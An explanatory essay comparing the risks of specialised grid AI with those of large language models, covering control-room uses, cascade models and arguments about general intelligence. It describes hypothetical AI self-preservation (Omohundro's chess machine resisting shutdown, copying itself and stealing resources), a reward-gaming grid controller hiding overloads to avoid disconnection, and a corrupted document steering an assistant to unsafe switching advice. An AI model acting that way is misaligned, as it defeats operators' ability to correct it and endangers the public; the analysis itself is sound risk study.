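# The risks of specialised AI in critical infrastructure compared with those of large language models

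## What specialised AI does in infrastructure and how its risk is compared

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, includes energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. These sectors depend heavily on one another, use a lot of old equipment and tolerate little failure.

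Much of the AI used in critical infrastructure is specialised, or narrow. Engineers build and train such a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting tomorrow's electricity demand, and it cannot do unrelated work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and it can follow instructions, write code and use software tools in many fields. Most public worry about AI concerns LLMs, which leaves open whether the risks of specialised systems match or exceed those of LLMs, and whether specialised systems could develop into generally capable AI. The electricity demand of AI data centres is a separate question, because it concerns the power AI uses and not its role in running the grid. *AI for the Grid*, a report by the think tank CSIS, projects that this demand will grow from 4 to 84 gigawatts by 2030.

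This section starts with the grid because almost everything else needs electricity and errors there spread. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US federal energy regulator, describes each of North America's interconnected grids as "essentially one large machine". Customers consume power the instant generators produce it. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England.

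### A day in the control room

Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead, along with the wind and sunshine that will meet part of it. They need this notice because a steam plant can take several hours to start producing, while a gas turbine takes minutes. Forecasting is an established use of specialised AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, describes tools that predict the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. These tools make forecasts at five-minute intervals for the next two hours and at hourly intervals for the next day and the next week. An ensemble averages forecasts from seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

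If a demand forecast is too low, too few plants will be warmed up when the demand arrives. The error takes hours to have an effect, and operators can see actual demand rising above the forecast. They can call on reserves, though by then it may be too late to start a cold steam plant. Errors in weather-based line ratings, another use that CSIS describes, leave operators less time to respond. A power line can carry more in cool wind than in hot, still air, so a model that overestimates the limit could lead operators to overload the line as soon as they next adjust the generators.

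Sensors report voltages, power flows and switch positions every few seconds, but some readings are wrong and some never arrive. Software called a state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to estimate the grid's current condition. A specialised model could help by flagging readings that do not fit a sensor's usual pattern, which ERCOT lists as a candidate use. Errors at this step are troublesome because every later calculation starts from the estimate, and a wrong estimate can make a grid with a problem appear healthy.

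From that estimate, computers run a power flow: they calculate the voltages and line flows that follow from the grid's generation, demand and connections. Nobody picks a route for electricity. It divides among all the available paths, more of it along those that oppose it least, so opening one line shifts the flow on many others. In the simplified version that engineers use for quick studies, the flow between points *i* and *j* is

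$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

where θ marks how far along its cycle the alternating voltage is at each end, and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The full version adds voltage levels and losses. It is nonlinear, and computers solve it by repeated approximation.

Operators use power flow calculations to check the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose three identical lines feed a city and each can carry 100 megawatts. Together they could carry 300, but if one failed at that load, the other two would have to take 150 each and would overload and trip as well, causing a small cascading failure. Under the N-1 rule, the operators may therefore send only 200 megawatts.

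To check a whole grid, software removes one component, runs the power flow, restores the component and moves on to the next. US reliability standards require an assessment of this kind at least every 30 minutes. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 runs to cover single failures and almost 50 million to cover pairs, so a neural network that approximates the answer in a fraction of the time is appealing. ERCOT uses security-constrained optimal power flow to look for the best generator settings that also allow the grid to withstand such failures. It reports that the heavy computation this requires forces it to limit what it studies in real time, and it expects that machine learning may allow it to study more.

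When such a network wrongly classifies the grid as safe, it leaves the grid in a condition where the next lightning strike could start a cascade. The error itself moves no equipment, and operators see no sign of the problem until the strike.

Dispatch turns plans into instructions. Market software selects the cheapest generators that can meet demand within the line limits, and an automatic loop corrects their output between selections. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Automatic Control Systems* (2021) describes how roughly 100 balancing areas in North America measure their frequency error and their power exchanges with neighbouring areas, typically every four seconds, and send adjustments to the participating generators. A model trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, could be used in dispatch to choose generator settings, battery charging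 or switching actions that reroute power. If nobody checked its output before it reached the equipment, a mistake would take effect within seconds or minutes.

Automatic protection works faster than any person could. Relays measure current and voltage on a line and open the circuit breakers when they detect a short circuit. Most modern relays take about 5 milliseconds to identify a fault, and some newer designs take 2. Clearing the fault takes longer. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) gives about 5 cycles of alternating current for faults in a relay's nearest zone, 25 for the next zone and 60 to 90 for the farthest. On a 60-hertz grid, that is from under a tenth of a second to a second and a half. A specialised model could help classify faults, and if a breaker opened by mistake, the error would be immediate and obvious.

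Some protection schemes cover whole regions. Engineers study a dangerous event in advance and set up an automatic response to it. On the lines that carry power from the Pacific Northwest to California, the loss of a line can switch off aqueduct pumps in the south and instantly cut hydroelectric output in the north. The U.S. Department of Energy says these schemes are hard to design because engineers must match responses to an exhaustive set of scenarios that they can only project.

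That difficulty is one reason to expect learned controllers in this part of the grid. The white paper describes control-centre tools as generally "slow, open loop, and involve humans", while relays are fast but use only local measurements. It proposes controllers between these two, which would use measurements from a wide area and act in anywhere from under a second to tens of seconds. A learned controller in this role would have the control room's reach but act too fast for a human to approve its actions.

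The same paper also offers some reassurance. If the communications behind frequency control failed completely, power plants would hold their last settings, and their governors, which regulate generator speed, would keep sharing out changes in load. The grid could run for a while without central control, though the risk would grow over time. A steady stream of wrong instructions would be harder to deal with than a loss of contact, because the plants would follow them.

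### Autonomy, generality and competence

A model's place in the control room determines how soon its errors matter, but not what kind of AI it is. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates three properties that discussions of "powerful AI" often conflate: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can be high in one and low in the others. A top chess program, for example, is extremely competent at chess but can do nothing else.

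Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building smarter-than-human general AI, distinguishes narrow from general-purpose systems by whether people can predict the range of things they can do. A chess program's moves may baffle a grandmaster, but people know it will only play chess. General-purpose systems can develop unexpected abilities, as GPT-4 did when its developers trained it to predict text and it acquired abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended. This distinction is useful for infrastructure, but a system with a predictable list of actions can still have unpredictable effects. For example, a controller that only opens and closes switches could black out a region by operating them in an unlucky sequence.

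The table shows roughly where four systems that come up often in the debate fall. A grid foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many grids and meant for reuse in several grid calculations. An LLM agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Low: outputs a number for others to use | Very low: one quantity, usually one region | High in conditions like those in its training data |
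| Reinforcement-learning grid controller | Low or high, depending on whether it may operate switches | Low: a fixed menu of actions | Can be high in simulation, less certain in unfamiliar conditions |
| Grid foundation model | Low | Moderate within power systems, none outside them | Varies with the grid and the calculation |
| LLM agent | Moderate to high, depending on its permissions | High | Strong at code and language, uneven in power engineering |

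The competence column goes out of date fastest. In August 2025, ERCOT listed several weaknesses of LLMs in grid work, including scarce domain-specific training data and poor adaptation to physical principles. General models have improved a great deal since then.

Autonomy, unlike the other two properties, depends heavily on the people who install the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability, and that evaluators should therefore measure the two separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on the same distinction, with one scale for an agent's inherent technical abilities and another for what an organisation allows it to do.

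*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) profiles systems as different as AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy scale ranks a system that performs a single automated task below one that performs a range of them, which mixes independence with breadth, two properties that some other frameworks keep separate. The scale suits infrastructure badly, because a learned relay that trips power lines without human approval would rank near the bottom. Efficacy, roughly the ability to change one's surroundings, is a more helpful addition. A simple algorithm that controls a circuit breaker has more of it than a highly capable one that can only write reports.

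### Advisory and closed-loop use

AI can be used in an advisory role, where a person decides after seeing its output, or in a closed loop, where its output acts on equipment without a person approving each action. CSIS reports that grid operators prefer advisory use, and fewer than a quarter of the operators in an International Energy Agency survey used AI in daily operations.

The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. A load forecast looks purely advisory, but if it feeds straight into dispatch software and nobody checks each value, the forecaster is already part of a control loop. Human approval can also become a formality. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's general-purpose assistant and an attacker corrupts one of the documents it draws on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action,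 and the person on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it resembles normal procedure. This scenario does not depend on the assistant being an LLM. Operators could place the same trust in a specialised tool with a good track record, and CSIS notes that black-box tools for real-time decisions are hard to verify before operators act on them.

Closed-loop systems also vary in how much they can control. A controller that can shift a battery's output by 2% poses very different risks from one that can open any line in the region. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which engineers limit an AI system's permissions and connections, keep a way to undo its actions and require human approval for certain steps.

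### Six parts of a risk profile

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) lists the usual components of a risk, which are its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. Infrastructure risks need a fuller profile, because two failures that are equally likely and equally harmful can leave operators with very different chances to intervene. The profile should cover likelihood, size of harm, speed, detectability, reversibility and cause.

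The likelihood of harm is the hardest part to estimate. Grid emergencies are rare, so training data and test records include few of them, and conditions during emergencies differ most from those a model learned from. The size of the harm depends mostly on which equipment the system can affect and how much spare margin the grid has that day.

Fast failures are often easier to detect than slow ones. A false relay trip happens in a fraction of a second and sets off alarms, whereas a contingency model that misses one dangerous outage can go on missing it for months. The slow failure may be worse for operators. Failures also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Operators can restart a generator or reclose a line, but they may wait a long time for a replacement if a large transformer burns out.

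Cause takes four forms.

- Error: the system gives a wrong output with nobody trying to make it do so.
- Attack: somebody tampers with the system, for instance by feeding it false sensor readings or corrupting an update.
- Misuse: somebody puts a working system to a harmful purpose. LLMs are the familiar worry here, since they can help to write malicious code, but a specialised model that ranks the most damaging line failures would also make a good target list.
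- The system's own goals: the system pursues something its designers did not want.

The last of these means different things for different systems. A reinforcement-learning controller is trained to maximise the reward its designers wrote. If the reward leaves out wear on the switches, the controller may wear them out, but engineers can at least check the formula for the omission. Aguirre argues that an AI system can also develop goals that are only indirectly linked to its training objective. Arguments about advanced general-purpose AI depend mainly on that possibility, but it is hard to see what form it would take in a load forecaster.

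### What "comparable risk" can mean

Whether specialised AI is as risky as LLMs can depend on whether risk means expected yearly harm, the worst plausible accident or loss of control.

Expected yearly harm multiplies how often each kind of accident happens in a year, *f*, by the damage it does, *h*, and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_i f_i h_i$$

In an invented example, a hundred forecasting errors a year at $1 million each and one $10 billion blackout per century both amount to an expected harm of $100 million a year. A comparison of expected harm must specify whether it covers single systems or all systems in use, and what the systems would replace. One closed-loop grid controller might carry more expected harm than one LLM that drafts emails, while all LLMs in use might carry more than all grid controllers because people use LLMs for many more things. If a forecasting system replaces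 a less accurate method, its errors still cost money, but it reduces harm overall.

Comparing systems by their worst plausible accident ignores how often accidents happen, as long as they meet some minimum likelihood. By this measure, what the AI controls can matter more than how general it is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter treatment for systems specialised for critical infrastructure control, aviation or financial market operations than for equally capable general-purpose systems, on the ground that the same capability has different worst cases in different domains. The EU's AI Act follows a similar logic when it classes AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk.

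North America has four large grids, connected electrically only by a few small direct-current ties, so a cascade in one should not spread to the others. This separation would offer less protection if operators in all four grids bought the same flawed model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised AI supply chain can create common-mode risk, in which otherwise independent organisations fail together because they depend on the same component. Even so, the range of possible disasters is narrower for grid AI than for a capable LLM, which people can use for cyberattacks on several sectors at once or for weapons development.

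Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Aguirre sees this danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high competence, and thinks societies can govern the risks of narrower tools. On the autonomy scale in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a closed-loop grid controller could reach the level at which a system works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. The next level requires a system to be able to acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify its own deployment, and a controller limited to a fixed set of switching actions can do none of these.

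A fast controller could still act too quickly for its operators to intervene during the few seconds or minutes a cascade takes. Thapa and colleagues treat this as a failure of control authority, and it does not require general intelligence. But the operators could disconnect the controller afterwards and return to their older methods. They might not have that option with an agent that could copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown.

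## Arguments about whether serious harm requires general intelligence

An AI system probably needs general intelligence to copy itself or resist shutdown. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer that warns about narrow AI, accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost everything humans can. But serious harm doesn't require a system that general. AI abilities have advanced unevenly, and the article concludes that the first harm to a whole society may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest.

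Its examples have little to do with infrastructure. Most involve a person misusing AI to make a weapon or attack computers, and one concerns GPT-4o, a large language model. The argument that specialised infrastructure AI could cause serious harm has a different basis. Such a system may act directly on equipment, faster than people can intervene, and the equipment may belong to a network in which one failure leads to others. Few members of the public know that the system exists.

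### Speed, coupling and scrutiny

A circuit breaker that opens at the wrong moment has the same effect whether the command came from a frontier language model, a small neural network or a faulty relay. The amount of harm depends on the electrical network around the breaker.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential account of why small faults cause large accidents in some systems, starting with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that four things went wrong there, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the faults produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

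Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anybody has worked out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they are inherent in the system, however rare.

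Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, explains that the grid counts as tightly coupled because storing electricity has rarely been worth the cost, so generation must match consumption at every moment. Grids have since added batteries, which provide limited slack.

Perrow's theory does not refer to how intelligent any part of the system is. A learned controller could tighten coupling by removing the delay in which a person might notice something odd, and could increase interactive complexity by adding a component whose responses its designers cannot fully list. Thapa and colleagues describe how protective systems placed near one another could respond to each other's actions, creating feedback that amplifies a disturbance each was supposed to dampen. Engineers who tested each system alone would not see this.

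Perrow also identified a dilemma in controlling systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult. But people close to the equipment also need control, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. A fast automated controller with measurements from a wide area could meet the first need. To meet the second, it would also have to cope with combinations of failures that were absent from its training, which is where a specialised system is likely to be weakest.

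Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise risk, but reject his conclusion that they make accidents inevitable. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs, separate parts and install interlocks that prevent dangerous actions. Nor do they need to foresee every cause of an accident to protect against it, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing how a ship might sink.

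This objection is a good one for grid AI, since how much the AI adds to the coupling is largely a choice. An interlock that stops a controller from opening more than one line in ten minutes would work even if nobody understood the controller. But it would also give up some of the speed and flexibility the operator bought the controller for, and Dulac and colleagues accept that designers choose tight coupling for its efficiency.

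There is some disagreement about whether the grid fits Perrow's theory. A rival school studied "high-reliability organisations", which seem to run hazardous operations with very few accidents, and included grid management among its cases. Dulac and colleagues reply that the systems this school studied are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. They support this in detail for air traffic control and aircraft carriers, but not for electricity. Brown's point about matching supply and demand suggests that the grid is at least tightly coupled.

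Perrow used the term "normal accident" sparingly. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was one, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tried very hard to be safe. Ordinary component failures are far more common, and organisations can prevent them. Many plausible AI accidents on a grid would be of this ordinary kind. For example, a forecaster might fail in an ice storm because nobody tested it on ice storms before the utility installed it.

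The claim about scrutiny is the weakest part of the case. Public debate concentrates on language models, but the grid has its own regulators, mandatory reliability standards and engineers who are slow to trust new tools. A stronger concern is that these regulators and engineers may be checking the wrong things. For example, a rule that operators must check the grid every 30 minutes gives less protection if a learned model does the check badly.

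### An illustrative cascade

A simple model shows how much coupling matters. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, treated blackouts as a branching process, which scientists also use for family trees and epidemics. Failures happen in stages. Each failure in one stage causes a random number of failures in the next, and the average of that number is λ (lambda). If a disturbance starts with $Z_0$ failures, it causes on average $Z_0\lambda$ more in the next stage, then $Z_0\lambda^2$, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the stages shrink and the expected total is

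$$Z_0(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = \frac{Z_0}{1-\lambda}$$

Suppose a storm knocks out ten lines. The expected total is 20 failures if λ is 0.5 and 100 if λ is 0.9.

The average understates the difference. Dobson and colleagues assume that the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events. The chance that one failure leads to a total of more than ten is then about 1% when λ is 0.5 and about 17% when λ is 0.9. The chance of a total of more than a hundred is negligible when λ is 0.5 and nearly 2% when it is 0.9.

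A specialised AI system could affect the total number of failures in two ways. It could cause initial failures, for example by opening lines that it should have left closed, and the total would rise in proportion. It could also change λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The effect of that change depends on how stressed the grid already is. An increase in λ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected total by a quarter, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

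The system can raise λ without making a mistake. If a good forecasting model lets operators run lines closer to their limits, each line that fails will overload more of its neighbours. Dobson and colleagues cite evidence that power systems drift towards the critical point, λ = 1, because society wants both reliability and full use of expensive lines. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) suggests a similar compromise, in which electric companies try to eliminate the largest blackouts but accept smaller ones to save money. If that is right, operators may trade some of the safety that better AI provides for cheaper operation.

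A controller could equally well lower λ by quickly rerouting power or disconnecting a little demand after the first failure. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found that reducing propagation in the early stages of a cascade does the most to prevent long ones. A fast controller has its greatest advantage over a person in those early stages.

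Dobson and Carreras also measured λ on a real network, using 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years. They counted outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages more than a minute apart within a cascade as separate stages. This gave 5,227 cascades, most very short. Each initial outage led to an average of 0.18 outages in the next stage, but this rose in later stages to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, then levelled off at about 0.75. The average over all stages was 0.29.

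The illustrative value of 0.9 is therefore well above this utility's average, and even 0.5 is too high for the start of a typical cascade. Nor is λ constant. Most disturbances stop immediately, but λ rises in the few that continue, because each failure weakens the grid. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) reports the same increase. An average λ of 0.29 multiplies the initial failures by 1.4, but a disturbance that continued at 0.75 would multiply them by 4.

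*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) points out that a branching process gives the number of failures in a blackout but does not represent the physics or identify which lines fail or why. The paper extends the method to follow line outages, lost demand and isolated parts of the network together, and tests it on simulated cascades in a standard 118-node test grid. The grid turned out to be closer to the critical point when the model allowed one type of failure to cause another. Counting a single type can therefore make a network look safer than it is, and the same may apply to analyses that cover only the electricity sector.

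### Twenty operators and one model

A cascade needs a path from one failure to the next. Common-mode failure does not.

Suppose that each of twenty operators uses a learned model to judge whether its grid is safe, and that each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. These numbers are again illustrative. If the models fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is

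$$0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

which for practical purposes is never. If the operators all use one model, and a failure disables it everywhere, the chance is 1%.

The expected number of failures across the twenty operators is 0.2 a year, whether they use independent models or share one. With independent models, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one operator has a failure. With a shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that all twenty have one at the same time, and otherwise none do. The shared model is worse if twenty simultaneous failures do more than twenty times the damage of one. This might be true on a grid, because an operator in trouble normally turns to its neighbours for power, crews and spare equipment.

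Both cases are extremes. Models from different suppliers may still learn from the same public data or depend on the same weather forecast. If only 5% of each model's failures came from such a common cause, the chance of all twenty failing together in a given year would be 0.05 × 0.01, or once in 2,000 years. That is rare, but far more likely than if the models failed independently.

A model shared by twenty grids need not fail on all of them at once, because the grids differ in weather, equipment and demand. A flaw that appears only in extreme heat would not affect the cooler ones. Sharing also pays for better testing. If twenty customers' fees let the supplier cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a joint failure also falls tenfold. The danger is greatest when something reaches every copy at the same time, such as a bad software update or a deliberate attack.

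This arithmetic applies equally to load forecasters and language models. Thapa and colleagues expect general-purpose models to create more of this exposure, because a few companies supply them and many products reuse them. This suggests that common-mode risk may be worse for LLMs if operators give them comparable authority.

### Whether normal mechanisms would cope

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considered an extreme version of the scenario, in which people depend so heavily on a service such as the internet or the electrical grid that losing it would be a global catastrophe, and a single AI system runs it for efficiency. One bug or virus could then cause havoc. Ngo accepted that the harm would be enormous but called this a "fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle". He expected people's mistrust of AI and doubts about its robustness to help.

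This argument has considerable merit. Grid engineers have planned for cascades for decades, and the N-1 rule exists because they expect components to fail without warning. They already know that one controller for a whole continent would be a single point of failure. A company that wanted to build one would also have to persuade the operators of roughly 100 North American balancing areas to hand over their authority, in an industry that prefers advisory tools.

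Ngo made the related argument that to do extreme harm against creative human opposition, an AI system would have to take account of a very wide range of facts about the world, which would require reasoning about as general as a person's. He later stopped fully endorsing this part of the essay, because he seemed to have misread the argument he was answering. His argument is persuasive for harms that take months, because people have time to investigate and respond. It is much less persuasive for a cascade that is over before anybody has opposed it.

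A reader of Ngo's essay offered a counterexample from finance. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. Regulators brought in new rules, but in August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds (bundles of investments that trade like shares) diverged from the value of their holdings. The reader cited these events as evidence that markets are fragile, and doubted that existing mechanisms could easily stop people from using narrow AI to manipulate markets.

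The counterexample does expose a gap in Ngo's scenario, which involves one centralised system with one bug. The trouble in the stock market in 2010 came from many automated systems reacting to one another. Even if regulators forbade a single AI from running the grid, hundreds of separate controllers could still fail in this way. Such failures are also harder to foresee, since each controller may work as intended.

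But it is weak evidence against Ngo's claim, which was about a global catastrophe. Neither crash came close to one, and although normal mechanisms failed to prevent the crashes, they limited and repaired the damage. The comparison with electricity is also loose. A grid is more vulnerable in one respect, because it has to balance supply and demand every instant, whereas an exchange can halt trading while people work out what happened. But grid operators follow common reliability rules and have reasons to help their neighbours, while traders compete to exploit each other's mistakes.

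The research on cascades suggests a different problem with Ngo's answer. If electric companies accept some blackouts because preventing them all would cost too much, then normal mechanisms "handle" the risk by keeping it at a level that people will tolerate. That may well be enough to rule out the global catastrophe he had in mind, but it still allows regional blackouts that kill people and cost billions, which would be serious harm by most standards. Ngo's argument is therefore a better reason to discount the worst plausible accident than to discount a rise in expected yearly harm.

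### What general-purpose models change

Thapa and colleagues argue that general-purpose models disrupt infrastructure security in ways that specialised ones do not. Engineers have traditionally secured infrastructure on the assumption that components behave within known bounds, operational networks stay separate from other networks, procedures remain stable and decisions happen at human speed.

Bounded behaviour matters most when comparing specialised AI with large language models. An engineer can list what a load forecaster may output, reject values outside a sensible range and design the rest of the system around that list. Thapa and colleagues distinguish frontier AI from narrow AI by its ability to adapt to its context, reason across different kinds of information, use external tools and support partly autonomous work. An engineer can't write a comparable list for an assistant with these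 abilities. A sentence in a maintenance document could change what the assistant recommends, and if it has access to software tools, it could combine them in ways that nobody tested.

Their framework divides the resulting risk into five dimensions. Thapa and colleagues often note which problems conventional machine learning already had, and the table extends that comparison to specialised systems.

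| Dimension | What general-purpose models add | How far it applies to specialised AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence: new means of attack and defence | Help with reconnaissance, phishing and adapting attacks to industrial equipment | Little, though a grid model could help to choose targets |
| Infiltration pathways: ways in through data, models and suppliers | Retrieved documents, connected tools and staff who use unapproved chatbots | Partly: attackers can also corrupt a specialised model's training data or hide a backdoor in it |
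| Cross-system propagation: the spread of a failure | Shared foundation models and new software links between sectors | Strongly: a specialised model can start or speed up a cascade |
| Control authority: who really determines the outcome | Persuasive advice and work that people delegate through tools | Strongly in closed-loop use, and partly in advisory use because people trust automation too much |
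| Response capacity: whether organisations can detect, contain and recover | Prompts, retrieved sources and tool permissions that investigators must examine | Partly: staff still need to diagnose an opaque model and have a fallback ready |

General-purpose models add the most risk in the first two rows. They help attackers who have never interacted with the grid's own AI, and they take in text from many sources, any of which an attacker might corrupt. Specialised systems share these risks only in part, since they can help attackers select targets and can be trained on corrupted data.

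The difference is smaller in the lower rows of the table. In one example of cross-system propagation from Thapa and colleagues, a poisoned forecast leads to a dispatch error, then a cascade of relay operations, and finally an outage across several systems. The model that produces the forecast could easily be a specialised one. Protective relays in electricity grids already act faster than people can, so the gap between machine speed and human oversight is older there than frontier AI, although Thapa and colleagues treat it as a new challenge.

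The bounded deployment that Thapa and colleagues recommend would restore many of the limits engineers rely on, even for a language model. Their argument is therefore strongest for an LLM agent with access to operational tools, because such an agent combines the unpredictability of a general model with a specialised controller's ability to affect physical equipment.

The evidence behind the framework is uneven. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources, of which 157 concerned new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 concerned cross-system propagation. They describe the propagation evidence as sparse and say that AI-driven cascades between sectors are hard to observe. They searched specifically for work on frontier AI, language models, foundation models and agents. Their results can therefore show how general-purpose models threaten infrastructure, but not whether they threaten it more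 than specialised systems do. The search ended in January 2026, so it excluded most of a year in which general models improved quickly.

### From possible harm to likely harm

These arguments establish that specialised AI could cause serious harm and identify several mechanisms, but they do not estimate how often such harm would occur. Perrow's word "inevitable" is easy to misread, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run may not happen for a thousand years.

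His work on chemical disasters shows that dangerous failures can happen many times without causing a catastrophe. The leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because that also required the right wind, a population nearby, no warning and a poor emergency response. A dangerous error by a grid controller would likewise cause a catastrophe only if the network was stressed and operators or protective equipment failed to contain the error.

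Studying accidents more closely does not solve this. Perrow notes that investigators tend to blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same bias would affect a list of AI failures on grids. Counting publications does not solve the problem either, as Thapa and colleagues warn that their source counts do not represent how often incidents happen.

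Some of the missing numbers can be measured, however. Dobson and colleagues estimate that working out the probability of large cascades directly could take 1,000 to 10,000 real or simulated blackouts on a grid near the critical point. Estimating λ takes far fewer. In their tests on an idealised model, 20 cascades gave an estimate with a standard deviation of at most 0.13.

Even an error of 0.13 in λ may be too large where precision matters most. If the true value were 0.8, an error of that size either way would put the multiplier on initial failures anywhere from 3 to 14. With 1,000 cascades, the range would narrow to between 4.5 and 5.5. The utility that Dobson and Carreras studied recorded more than 5,000 cascades in ten years, so a large utility could plausibly compare λ before and after it installed a learned controller. It would still have to separate the controller's effect from those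 of new lines, new power plants and changes in the weather.

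## Arguments about whether a specialised system could become general

Comparing λ before and after a utility installs a learned controller only makes sense if the controller stays the same kind of system. Some arguments about AI suggest that it might not. A specialised system could become general by three routes, which debates often run together:

- Growth from within: a deployed system gains new abilities through its own learning, without anybody intending it.
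- Widening: developers train it on more grids, more tasks and more kinds of data.
- Combination: its owner connects it to a general-purpose model or replaces it with one.

Of the routes by which a specialised system could become general, only growth from within would happen without anyone deciding on it. The best-known arguments in AI theory concern this route, and an argument for one route may not support the others.

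### A chess machine that resists shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His favourite example was a machine that only plays chess. In the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design such a machine would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

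He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A chess machine cannot win games while it is off, so preventing a shutdown serves its goal. Better algorithms win more games, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. It also has a reason to protect its goal as it does so, since a version with a different goal might stop playing chess. Resources help with almost any goal, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the machine could use money for chess books and tutors. None of these steps depends on chess, so they would also apply to a machine whose goal was to keep a grid's voltage within limits.

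Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player, but they have not behaved as Omohundro describes. He mentions in passing that the system must be able to model the future effects of its actions and reason about them, and this condition explains the difference. A chess program models only the effects of moves on a board, and its model doesn't include a power switch, money or other computers. Omohundro therefore describes how a system with a narrow goal would behave if it already had a broad understanding, but he doesn't explain how a specialised system would acquire that understanding, which it would need to become general on its own.

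A specialised system might become general by improving itself. Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement, including all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference. But a controller that can only choose from a fixed set of switching actions cannot edit its own code. Omohundro replies that an intelligent machine would treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, but this again assumes the intelligence that the argument needs to explain. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, interprets his claim as covering the kinds of AI that already exist. On that reading, he was wrong about chess programs. If he meant only systems that understand their place in the world, his argument may well hold, but it does not apply to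 load forecasters.

A much weaker version could apply to a grid controller. Suppose operators disconnect a reinforcement-learning controller whenever a certain alarm sounds, and it earns no reward while disconnected. Trial and error will then favour actions that keep the alarm silent. Some of these might hide a problem instead of fixing it, for example by moving an overload to a line without a sensor. This would look like self-preservation, but the controller would need no concept of itself. Omohundro gives a similar example of a chess machine whose goal is to raise its win counter, which is easier to do by changing the number than by playing. Both examples involve faults in the reward, which can be dangerous but don't make a system more general.

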